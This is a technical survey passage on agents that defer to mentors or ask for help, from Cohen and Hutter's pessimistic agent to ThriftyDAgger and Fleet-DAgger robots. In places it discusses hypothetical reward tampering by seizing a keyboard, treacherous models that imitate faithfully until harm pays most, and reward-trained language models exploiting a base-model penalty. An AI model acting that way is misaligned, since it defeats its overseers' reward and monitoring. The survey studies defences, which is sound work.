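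The agent can also surpass its mentor. In a toy example, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent should also surpass human mentors, who often overlook patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real.

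Their main safety result is that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Designers don't have to describe the event, or even know that it is possible.

The proof uses an imaginary world model. For a catastrophe such as a dam failure, this model makes the same predictions as the correct one until the dam fails, then predicts zero reward forever. While the dam stands, no observation can lower the model's weight relative to the correct model's. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, and any policy whose next action breaks the dam has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore takes some other action or, if every policy has a worst-case value of 0, asks the mentor.

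The guarantee holds with at least this probability:

*1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)*

Here w is the starting weight of the correct world model, and c is the weight of the dam-failure model as a fraction of w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, their product is 0.00001. A β of 0.99 then gives a bound of −999, which guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. The theorem shows that a safe β exists, but a designer who can't describe the catastrophe can't work out c, and so can't use the theorem to find that β.

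The event also has to be simple enough for a model with limited time and memory to recognise. The proof doesn't depend on the event being bad, so the agent will avoid harmless or useful new events as readily as dam failures. A very pessimistic agent may therefore leave many good things undone unless the mentor does them first.

Cohen and Hutter hope that pessimism would also stop an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator types the reward at a keyboard. One model predicts that the reward equals whatever number somebody enters, and another predicts that it equals the operator's satisfaction. Both fit the data as long as the operator is honest. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to see which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would evaluate that plan using the satisfaction model, which predicts a low reward. Cohen and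 Hutter present this argument as motivation and say readers should demand a more rigorous one.

### Why the correct model has to be a candidate

All these results assume that the correct model is among the candidates from the start. In the three-model example, suppose the real mentor never takes action 1, but A, B and C are still the only candidates. Each answer shifts weight towards C, which comes closest, until C is the only model the imitator keeps. The lowest probabilities are then 0.2 and 0.8, which sum to 1, so the imitator never queries the mentor again and takes action 1 a fifth of the time.

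The pessimistic agent's performance results fail in a similar way. If the correct world model is a candidate, any other model that keeps its weight must make increasingly accurate predictions, so the models in the set end up agreeing on the right answer. Without the correct model, they may agree on a wrong answer, and the agent will then neither match the mentor nor have any sign that it should ask. These results also require the mentor's real policy to be among the mentor models.

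The safety proof requires the correct world model because the dam-failure model is a copy of it. A copy of an incorrect model makes the same mistakes, so the data may eliminate both from the set before the dam is at risk.

In theory, the remedy is to include every model a computer could run, but Cohen and colleagues concede that a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. They think it plausible that the guarantees would roughly hold if the list included a good approximation, but they do not prove it.

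### Too many questions

The harshest criticism of the imitator concerned the number of queries. It came from the online discussion *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where the paper's result was presented as a defence against treacherous models, which imitate a person faithfully until a bad action would do the most harm.

One participant described a case with N equally plausible models, of which one is correct. At most decisions, every model except one bad one gives the right action. At one decision, which the imitator can't identify in advance, all the bad models give the same catastrophic action and only the correct model differs. The one model that differs could always be the correct one, so the imitator has to ask the mentor every time. Each answer rules out just one bad model, so a thousand models require a thousand queries. The participant guessed that the correct model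 of a real person might start with a weight below 2 to the power −10¹⁴, which would require an absurd number of queries.

Cohen accepted the arithmetic but found the case unrealistic. He argued that early on, most wrong models will mispredict almost anything the mentor does, so a single query may eliminate half of them. For the same reason, Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which usually raises the weight of the correct model quickly. Both replies assume that the wrong models are wrong in ordinary situations, so they help less against models that are wrong only at carefully chosen moments.

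Another participant proposed a rule that needs fewer queries. It assumes two actions, a mentor who never acts randomly, and malign models with a combined weight of at most ε. It also assumes that the correct model has a weight of at least δ, so the system can discard any model with less weight. The system acts if the models favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than ε, or if all the models agree. Otherwise it asks the mentor, which happens roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ times.

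If ε is 1% and δ is 0.01%, that is about 7 + 100 queries, compared with up to 10,000 if each query removes a single model of the minimum weight. But nobody knows the ratio ε/δ for a real system, and one participant thought there was a significant probability that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Running all the competing models would also multiply the computation by about ε/δ.

### Harm from the mentor, and harm from waiting

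The theorem about unprecedented events doesn't cover events that the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter reply that designers can pick a mentor they trust not to cause a given catastrophe. This requires less of the mentor than supervision would, because a supervisor has to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions in time to stop it, while a mentor only has to avoid carrying one out. People avoid many disasters that they couldn't recognise in advance, because causing them would take a complicated series of steps.

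The reply is reasonable for a mentor in familiar surroundings, but weaker when the agent has led the mentor into an unfamiliar situation and hands over a single decision there. In the cost model from the introduction, the theorem sets the mentor's error rate e to zero for the event that matters most.

A mistake by the mentor also has a lasting effect. If the mentor breaks a dam and rewards continue, the model that predicted zero reward forever drops out of the set. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the agent won't break a dam itself.

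The formal agents also lose nothing by waiting for an answer, because their environment doesn't change until the mentor has acted. The forum participants questioned whether waiting is safe, and suggested that many well-behaved systems could all stop for an answer at once.

### From theory to usable systems

Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for the pessimistic agent plans by listing every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards. With two actions, ten observations and two rewards, each step has 40 possible combinations. If each step's delay reduces a reward's value by 10% and the designer wants values accurate to 0.01, the algorithm has to look 44 steps ahead and list about 10⁷⁰ sequences for each world model. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only with very simple classes of models, and offer it as a pattern for approximations.

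Some researchers have looked for guarantees that don't require Bayesian inference. Others replace the full set of weighted models with something that needs less computation, such as an ensemble of neural networks, but then the proofs no longer apply.

Language models are an obvious place to use the imitator. Developers often train them for reward while penalising departures from a base model that predicts human text. The penalty is the KL divergence, which grows when the trained system favours actions to which the base model assigns low probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may fail. In an unfamiliar situation, a Bayesian base model assigns some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take, because it can't rule those actions out, and a system trained for reward can exploit this.

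Suppose models with 1% of the weight predict that a person would take a harmful action, and the rest assign it a probability of 0. The averaged prediction is 0.01, and a system that always takes the action incurs a penalty of only ln 100 (about 4.6). Under the imitator's minimum rule, the probability is 0 and the penalty is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues therefore propose the imitator as the base model. In their experiments with the language model Mixtral, training for reward exploited the ordinary base model, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They could not test the proposed replacement because nobody has a workable approximation of it.

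*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a similar set of leading theories to cap the probability of harm. If α is less than δ times the correct theory's starting weight, that theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is then a safe upper limit. With a starting weight of 1% and δ at 5%, α must be below 0.0005. A system could refuse any action whose limit is too high, but one far-fetched theory in the set would be enough to block a harmless action.

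*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that uses no weights. It starts with k generative models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without needing to know which. The system draws a response from one of the models at random. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it rejects the response, it tries again, up to R times, and then abstains.

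With s = 1 and a single round, this is the imitator's rule with a cautious default in place of the mentor. On the three models in the first table, it returns action 1 with probability 0.2 and action 2 with probability 0.3, and it abstains half the time. With three rounds, it abstains only 12.5% of the time (0.5³), but it returns action 1 with probability 0.35, above the 0.2 that model C gives it. More rounds therefore make the system more useful but weaken the protection. The rule replaces the assumption that one of the models is correct with the assumption that some of them are safe, which may be easier to defend.

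*Reliable Consensus Sampling*, the follow-up scheme in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), removes the abstention. If every round fails, the system shortlists the rejected responses that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the most support after leaving out the s lowest probabilities. The safety proof relies on a large number of rounds, which makes this fallback rare as long as the models overlap. With an overlap of 0.5 and ten rounds, the fallback is used about once in a thousand requests. If the safest models share no responses, it is used every time, and the system answers whenever the original method would have declined.

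## How few questions can prevent an irreversible mistake

Cohen and Hutter's guarantees rely on Bayesian inference over a list of models that includes the correct one, which is rarely practical. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead assumed that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is probably safe in a similar one. They then worked out how often an agent has to ask for help to avoid an irreparable mistake.

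In their model, the agent receives an input in each of T rounds and either picks an action or queries the mentor, whose policy never changes. The payoff of a round is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

The agent never sees these payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't find out how likely a crash was. The agent learns only from queries, which show what the mentor does with the current input.

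### How small risks add up

A risk of 0.1% per round seems small, but the chance of surviving 1,000 such rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Most learning theory adds up losses and asks only that the average loss per round shrink towards zero as T grows. For catastrophes, that standard is too weak. The table shows the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the risk per round shrinks with T at three different speeds:

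| Rounds T | Risk of 1/√T | Risk of 1/T | Risk of 1/T^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 99.9% |

The average risk goes to zero in all three columns, but the total risk goes to zero only in the last. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the gap between the agent's and the mentor's overall chances of avoiding catastrophe to go to zero as T grows. They also require the share of rounds with a query to go to zero.

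### Local generalization

The agent has to infer something about inputs it has not asked about. The assumption that allows this is called local generalization:

*|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′*

Here μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a on input x, π(x) is the mentor's action on x, and L is a constant. The left-hand side is the change in payoff on x from using the mentor's action for x′ instead of the mentor's action for x. If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, this substitution changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01.

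*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, width would be a poor measure of similarity, and a better measure would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or how such a measure represents the inputs, but it does need to find out how far a new input is from earlier ones.

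Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. The 2024 paper proves that no agent with a vanishing query rate can do this in general, even when the mentor's policy is simple.

### Why rare questions can fail

Local generalization alone is not enough either. For any agent whose query rate goes to zero, Plaut and colleagues construct an environment where the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

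The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The construction divides this interval into f equal sections, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query therefore reveals the safe action in one section but nothing about the others.

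Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. The proof sets f, the number of sections, to the geometric mean of these two numbers, about 31,600. At least 97% of the sections never get a query, so the agent can only guess there, and it guesses wrong about 484,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 126,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 2%. With 10,000 queries in 100 million rounds, that chance falls to about four in a million.

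The number of sections has to be in this middle range. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, the wrong action would be so close to safe that an agent choosing it every time would still have at least a 61% chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake.

This is a worst-case result. The mentor's policy becomes more complicated as T grows, because f grows with T, and the agent always faces more sections than it can ask about.

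### When the mentor's policy is simple

An agent can do much better if the number of sections stays fixed. Suppose the mentor takes one action below some threshold on the line and the other action above it. For policies like this, the 2024 paper gives a simple algorithm, in which the designer chooses a number g:

1. Divide the line into buckets of length 1/g.
2. Ask the mentor about the first input in each bucket, and reuse the answer for later inputs in that bucket.
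3. After T/g rounds in a bucket, split it in half, and ask again in a half that has no answer yet.

With a million rounds and g = 10,000, each bucket is 0.0001 long and splits after 100 rounds. The agent can make mistakes only in the bucket that contains the threshold. If L is 1, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the bucket adds at most 0.01 before it splits. This limit halves with each split, so the total added risk stays below 0.02. The agent asks at most 50,000 times, or in 5% of rounds. With a billion rounds and g = 1 million, the total added risk is below 0.002 and the agent asks in at most 0.5% of rounds.

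The result depends on mistakes near the threshold being nearly harmless. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) considers a similar threshold, but every mistake does the same harm, however close the input is to the threshold. An adversary can then always present the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold. Midpoints helped the learner in the guessing game from the introduction, but here each one forces it to guess blindly or ask an expert, which also counts as a loss, so its total losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Under local generalization, the same adversary does little harm, because after twenty halvings the input is within a millionth of the threshold, where both actions are almost equally safe.

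### The general algorithm

For inputs with more dimensions, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows. The class also has to be one that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Either of these conditions is sufficient:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force even the best deterministic learner to make.
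- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are "smooth". The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the policies can assign every possible combination of two actions. Smooth means that no region of inputs is more than a fixed number of times likelier than it would be under a uniform distribution.

Threshold policies have a VC dimension of 1, because none can assign the upper action to the lower of two inputs and the lower action to the higher one. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold. Smoothness prevents the adversary from choosing inputs this way.

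The agent starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives them equal weights. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the nearest stored input on which the mentor took that action. If it is farther away than a set distance, ask the mentor and store the answer.
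4. If it is close enough, take the proposed action.

The weighted list of policies resembles an ensemble, but the agent does not query when the policies disagree. It asks either at random, to learn which policies are good, or because an input is far from any relevant input it has already asked about.

The random queries limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the harm from each. With a million rounds and one dimension, the distance threshold is 0.0001. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk if L is 1, so the total extra risk is about 1%. A longer run needs a smaller threshold, so the agent has to know the number of rounds, T, in advance.

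With n dimensions, the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 5/6 for one dimension, but 41/42 for ten, which is close to the exponent of 1 for asking every time.

The algorithm avoids Bayesian inference, but the mentor's policy still has to be in the class, much as Cohen and Hutter's correct model had to be among the candidates. The list of policies can also be far too long to use. In this example, the paper's upper bound on the list's length is about 10²⁸ policies for a class with a VC dimension of 5.

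### Mistakes that change what happens next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. That comparison misses the harm from an action that takes the agent somewhere the mentor would never have gone. The 2025 paper therefore lets each follow its own path from the same starting point, with no resets, and compares their total rewards.

Its "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why the agent needs help. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can only guess which is which, but a mentor who knows can tell it in one answer.

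Plaut and colleagues assume that local generalization also applies to where actions lead. If the agent uses the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the possible next states hardly change. Under this assumption, they prove that an algorithm guaranteed to keep the extra risk of catastrophe small in the earlier model also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The proof treats leaving the mentor's path as a kind of catastrophe. Rewards are at most 1 per round, so leaving the path reduces the total reward over T rounds by at most about T. With a million rounds and an extra risk of 3%, the expected loss is therefore at most about 30,000.

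Earlier results with a mentor, including Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), assumed a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about each one. The 2025 result allows infinitely many. It also needs fewer queries than the 2024 algorithm, with a total that grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The lost reward grows at the same rate, apart from a logarithm. The table shows what these growth rates imply if every constant is 1 and there are no logarithms:

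| Dimensions | Share of queries in a million rounds, 2024 | Same, 2025 | Rounds until the 2025 share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 53% | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10²² |

The agent has to cover the space of inputs with answers, and the number of answers needed multiplies with each dimension. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples so that the agent doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

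### Learning without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that has nobody to ask. It already has a policy that works in familiar situations. For each input, it either commits to this policy or abstains.

Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The rewards for committing on two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Committing is beneficial at a central point, and an input's distance from that point measures how unfamiliar the input is. When the agent commits, it sees a noisy version of the reward. Its losses relative to always making the better choice should grow more slowly than T.

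The paper proves two impossibility results. One concerns an agent that tries out its policy without checking how unfamiliar the input is. Suppose this unfamiliarity, measured as a distance, is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and that committing to the policy earns 1 minus the distance. Committing in the first round then loses 1, 3 or 7 in the first three cases. These cases add 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 to the expected loss, and each later case adds almost 1, so the expected loss is infinite. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing does not help.

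The other result shows that caution can also fail. Suppose there are T rounds and every input is at distance T. Committing earns either 1 every time or 1 − LT every time, and the agent can't tell which until it commits. If it never commits, it misses a total reward of T in the good case. If it commits even once, it loses LT − 1 in the bad case. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, these losses are 1,000 and 999. If the two cases are equally likely, the agent's average loss is at least about 500, and this minimum grows in proportion to T.

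Liaw and Plaut therefore give the agent a trusted region around the central point:

1. Abstain whenever the input is outside a ball of radius ln T.
2. Divide the ball into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. Commit on inputs inside the ball, and record the average reward in each cube.
4. Abstain permanently in a cube once its average is below zero even after adding a margin for noise and for variation within the cube.

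With a million rounds the radius is about 13.8, so if L is 1, a mistake inside the ball costs at most about 14. The agent can make up for that over a million rounds, and so it can afford to experiment there. If s measures the noise in the rewards, the expected loss grows no faster than:

*(L + s²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × probability that an input is outside the ball*

The last term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside the ball. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the probability that an input falls outside the ball goes to zero as the ball grows, so the whole expression grows more slowly than T. But this probability can shrink very slowly. If the chance that an input lies beyond a given distance is 1 divided by that distance, about 7% of inputs fall outside the ball in a run of a million rounds and 5% in a run of a billion.

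The first term grows quickly with the number of dimensions, because the agent has to learn about each cube separately. With a million rounds, there are about 2,800 cubes in one dimension, 600,000 in two and 44 million in three. An agent that always abstains loses at most T. If L + s² and the hidden constant are both 1, the bound falls below T only after tens of millions of rounds in one dimension and about 10²⁰ in two. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their bound is most meaningful in low dimensions.

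They also point out that no single loss in this model is irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for it. That is a weaker idea of catastrophe than the one in the papers with a mentor, and it doesn't fit a fatal crash.

### What the agent learns from a query

Abstaining earns 0 whether committing would have earned 1 or lost 1,000, so the agent has no more information when the same input comes up again. The digit classifier's "help" action had the same limitation.

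Suppose 10,000 of a million inputs are clustered at a distance of 20, outside the trusted region, and committing would earn 1 on each. The agent abstains on all of them and loses 10,000. If it could ask a mentor about the first one and reuse the answer on similar inputs, it would lose almost nothing.

A query also has an advantage over committing because the agent learns what to do without risking the action itself. But it learns only what the mentor does, not how well that works. The agents in both mentor papers never use observed rewards, so they can't discover that the mentor is wrong. Liaw and Plaut's agent can discover that its own policy does harm in a particular cube, but only by causing some of that harm.

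When help is slow, the agent can ask for it and abstain while it waits, then use the answer the next time a similar input appears.

### How far the assumptions hold

The mentor in these proofs answers immediately in every round and always gives the same answer to the same input, whereas Cohen's imitator could learn from a mentor who chooses at random. The guarantees are also relative to the mentor, so they provide little protection if the mentor is careless. An agent that matches a mentor with a 0.01% risk of an irreversible mistake per round has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

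*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. Its learner pays for answers from experts who are not always available, and learns how to correct each expert's answers. But the best correction for each expert must follow a fixed rule, so an expert who makes more mistakes late in a shift would fit only if the rule's inputs reflect this. The guarantee also limits prediction errors but not the chance of an irreparable one.

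Local generalization is harder to check. Two computer commands can differ by a single space, yet one deletes a temporary folder and the other deletes everything. A good measure of similarity would place them far apart, but somebody has to find that measure, and the proofs assume that the agent measures distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't exist. If the detector is too sensitive, as with the harmless conversations in Swahili, the agent asks too often. Missing an unfamiliar input is more dangerous, because the agent would then act without asking.

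Liaw and Plaut's agent also depends on abstaining being safe in every situation. A fixed penalty for abstaining would be easy to include, since it only changes the point at which committing becomes worthwhile. A bigger problem arises if the harm from abstaining depends on the situation, as it did when Waymo's robotaxis stopped in traffic during a blackout in San Francisco. The agent would then have to learn where abstaining is dangerous, and it could face the Heaven or Hell problem again, with abstaining as one of the two actions.

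## Robots that set their threshold from a person's time budget

The formal agents in the last two sections query as often as their guarantees require, and the mentor always answers. But people who supervise robots have other work to do, and one person may oversee several robots. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the person therefore chooses how often the robot may interrupt them, and the robot uses this to calculate how doubtful a situation must be before it asks for help.

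The robot learns by imitating a person's demonstrations, but small errors take it into states that the demonstrations never covered. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a 2011 method, addresses this by having an expert label the states the robot actually visits with the action to take, then adding those labels to the training data. Labelling every state takes too much of the expert's time, so in later versions the expert labels only some of them.

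In HG-DAgger, a "human-gated" version, the person watches the robot and takes over when they see a need. This is still common. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), a model for folding clothes, an operator watches the robot and steps in. In "robot-gated" versions, the robot decides when to call the person. SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's action would differ much from the person's. LazyDAgger uses the same classifier but leaves the person in control for longer, and EnsembleDAgger measures disagreement in an ensemble. Designers had to tune the thresholds of these robot-gated methods by hand.

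### Novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger calls a person when either of two scores is too high. One of them, the novelty score, comes from an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the person's actions. An action is a list of numbers, such as the distance to move in each direction. The robot computes the variance of each number across the five networks and averages these variances to get the score.

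Novelty alone misses steps that are familiar but delicate. A feeding robot may have seen many demonstrations of a spoon approaching a mouth, so its networks largely agree. But a small error matters much more near the mouth than above the plate, and the variance does not reflect this.

The other score, risk, is meant to catch such steps. A separate network estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task if it carries on alone, and the risk is 1 minus this estimate. The estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar states, but a high novelty score should trigger a call in those states anyway. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the method's effectiveness depends on how accurately it estimates novelty and risk.

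### From a budget to a threshold

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person with this formula:

*B = C × (L + I)*

C is the expected number of calls in one attempt at the task, and I is the expected number of actions the person takes per call. L is the time lost per call in switching to the person and back, measured in timesteps of one action each. If the robot calls twice, and each call takes 10 timesteps for switching and 15 for the person's actions, the burden is 2 × (10 + 15) = 50 timesteps.

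The person's budget, α, is the share of timesteps in which the robot may call for help. After each attempt, the robot collects the novelty and risk scores of all the states it has visited under its own control. It sets each threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the corresponding scores, the value that a share α of them exceed.

Suppose the robot has visited 1,000 states and the budget is 1%. It sorts them by novelty and puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, so ten states are above it. Ten states are also above the risk threshold. The robot would have called in 1% of the states if these are the same ten, but in 2% if the two groups do not overlap, because either score is enough to trigger a call. A designer could guarantee that calls stay within 1% of the past states by giving each score half the budget.

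The overshoot also occurred in practice. Hoque and colleagues report that, with a budget of 1%, the robot switched to the person for novelty in 1.15% of steps and for risk in 0.79%, a total of 1.94%. They describe each figure as approximately within the budget. Dividing their count of 84 calls by the 5,847 steps the robot took itself gives a lower rate of about 1.4%, still above the budget.

The budget limits the number of calls (C) but not the time spent helping (I), so it controls the total burden only when switching takes much longer than helping. In the same run, the person took 4,153 of the 10,000 training steps, or about 49 per call. Someone who agreed to a 1% budget and expected to spend 1% of their time on the robot would have spent 42%.

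### Why the robot needs a stricter test to take over again

The calls last this long because of the rule for ending them. The robot takes control back only when both of these conditions hold:

- Its proposed action differs from the person's by less than the average difference on states the person has visited.
- Its estimated risk is below the median for the states it has visited.

In the example with 1,000 states, the robot's risk threshold makes it call the person in the ten riskiest states, but the robot takes over again only when the risk is lower than in about half of all the states. With a single threshold, it could take over just below the threshold, cross it again one step later and call the person back. A thermostat avoids the same problem by turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

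The return test can also use better evidence than disagreement between the robot's networks. While the person is in control, the robot can compare its own proposed action with what the person does.

### Results for one robot

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated arm that has to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. All the methods started from 30 demonstrations, but plain imitation, which never calls a person for help, got about 50% more data to compensate. After training, they ran each robot 100 times without help. ThriftyDAgger succeeded 73 times, human-gated HG-DAgger 57 times and plain imitation 24 times.

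The table compares the robot-gated methods. The calls and human steps are averages over successful attempts during training, and the last two columns apply the burden formula to them.

| Method | Successes alone, out of 100 | Calls | Human steps | Burden if L = 10 | Burden if L = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 3.89 | 19.8 | 59 | 253 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 1.46 | 13.2 | 28 | 101 |
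| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 | 52 | 96 |

ThriftyDAgger made the fewest calls but used the most human steps. On these figures, its burden is lower than LazyDAgger's only when a switch adds more burden than about 52 human steps.

The extra human steps also added training data, which makes the success rates harder to compare. During training, ThriftyDAgger collected 4,153 human actions, compared with 1,705 for HG-DAgger and 996 for LazyDAgger. A version of ThriftyDAgger that used novelty without risk succeeded 49 times, which fits the argument about delicate steps, but it had collected only 936 human actions. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because SafeDAgger collected 1,540 human actions, more than LazyDAgger, and succeeded half as often.

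When the trained robot could still call for help, it completed all 20 test runs, compared with 17 for SafeDAgger and 11 for LazyDAgger. But the person took about 20% of the steps in these runs.

In another test, a da Vinci surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs in a figure of eight, using only camera images. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 runs without help and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to mean much. Plain imitation failed every time. The researchers did not try the other robot-gated methods on this task.

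### One person and three robots

The strongest evidence about burden comes from a study with ten people. Each participant looked after three simulated robots that were threading rings, and played a memory game with pairs of cards between calls. With HG-DAgger they had to watch all three robots, so they didn't play. These are the averages over 350 timesteps:

| Method | Calls | Human steps | Tasks completed by the robots | Pairs of cards found |
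|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Here ThriftyDAgger did best in every column, including human steps. Participants also reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two. They found it hard to keep track of three robots at once and felt SafeDAgger kept asking for help in very similar states.

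Even so, the participants spent 179 of the 350 steps, or 51% of their time, controlling three robots. If each extra robot needed as much help, six would take up all of one person's time. Robots that called while the person was busy waited in a first-come, first-served queue.

### Sharing a few people among many robots

First come, first served is a poor rule if the third robot in the queue is about to fall over. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to choose which robot gets help when 100 robots share ten supervisors. All the robots use the same policy, so a correction to one of them improves the rest. At each timestep, the system does the following:

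1. Give every robot a priority score and rank the robots.
2. Keep each supervisor with their current robot for a minimum time, which was five steps in the simulations, and for longer if the robot still has a high priority.
3. Send each free supervisor to the highest-ranked robot that has no help.
4. Give no help to a robot whose score is zero, even if somebody is free.

In the preferred ranking, robots that have already failed come first, because a walking robot that has fallen over does nothing until somebody resets it. Robots whose ensembles disagree most come next, followed by those with the highest estimated risk of failing. Early in training, the system instead leaves fallen robots where they are and uses the supervisors' time for teaching, because the policy is still so poor that a robot would soon fall again after a reset.

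To compare rankings, Hoque and colleagues define the return on human effort:

*(supervisors / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time)*

In the simulations, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and human time was measured in units of 100 steps. Suppose 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 600 tasks using 5,900 steps of help. The return is 0.1 × 600 / (1 + 59) = 1. With half the help for the same 600 tasks, the return rises to about 2.

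The researchers simulated a walking humanoid, a four-legged robot and a robotic hand that turns a cube. Their ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives, which included random assignment and a ranking by ensemble disagreement. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, the advantage was small.

A system can raise its return by asking for very little help, so a high return doesn't necessarily mean that the robots perform well. Early in the cube task, ranking by disagreement alone had the highest return but completed very few tasks. Return is also a poor measure of what the robots learned. When the researchers ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps without further teaching, the hands trained with random assignment completed about 7,400 tasks, compared with 6,000 for the preferred ranking. For the four-legged robot, the preferred ranking only matched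 ranking by disagreement.

The physical test exposed another problem with relying on disagreement. When two directions for pushing a block are equally good, a person may choose either, so the robot becomes uncertain which to copy and asks for help it doesn't need. Cohen and Hutter's imitator doesn't have this problem because its models predict probabilities.

The number of supervisors also matters. With one supervisor for 100 walking robots, the robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them, which left no time for teaching. Twenty-five and 50 supervisors gave similar results, and ten gave the highest return.

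All the simulated supervisors were trained programs with identical skills, and they moved between robots without delay, so L, the burden formula's term for switching, is zero. A 2026 benchmark in *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* adds fatigue, differences in skill and delayed messages.

### Newer ways to decide when to ask

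Recent methods mostly keep the idea of a robot that calls for help, but change the score or the threshold.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) keeps the quantile threshold but applies it to a score that predicts whether a person would step in. The score is high where the robot's action differs from the expert's. In one example from a driving simulator, a car ahead suddenly turned right. The expert would have intervened, but an ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold. With 2,000 steps of expert help, the new method reached a success rate of 82%, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The quantile was set so that 5% of past states would trigger a call, but the expert took 24% of the steps because each call lasted many steps. The experts were trained networks, so the study doesn't show how people would cope.

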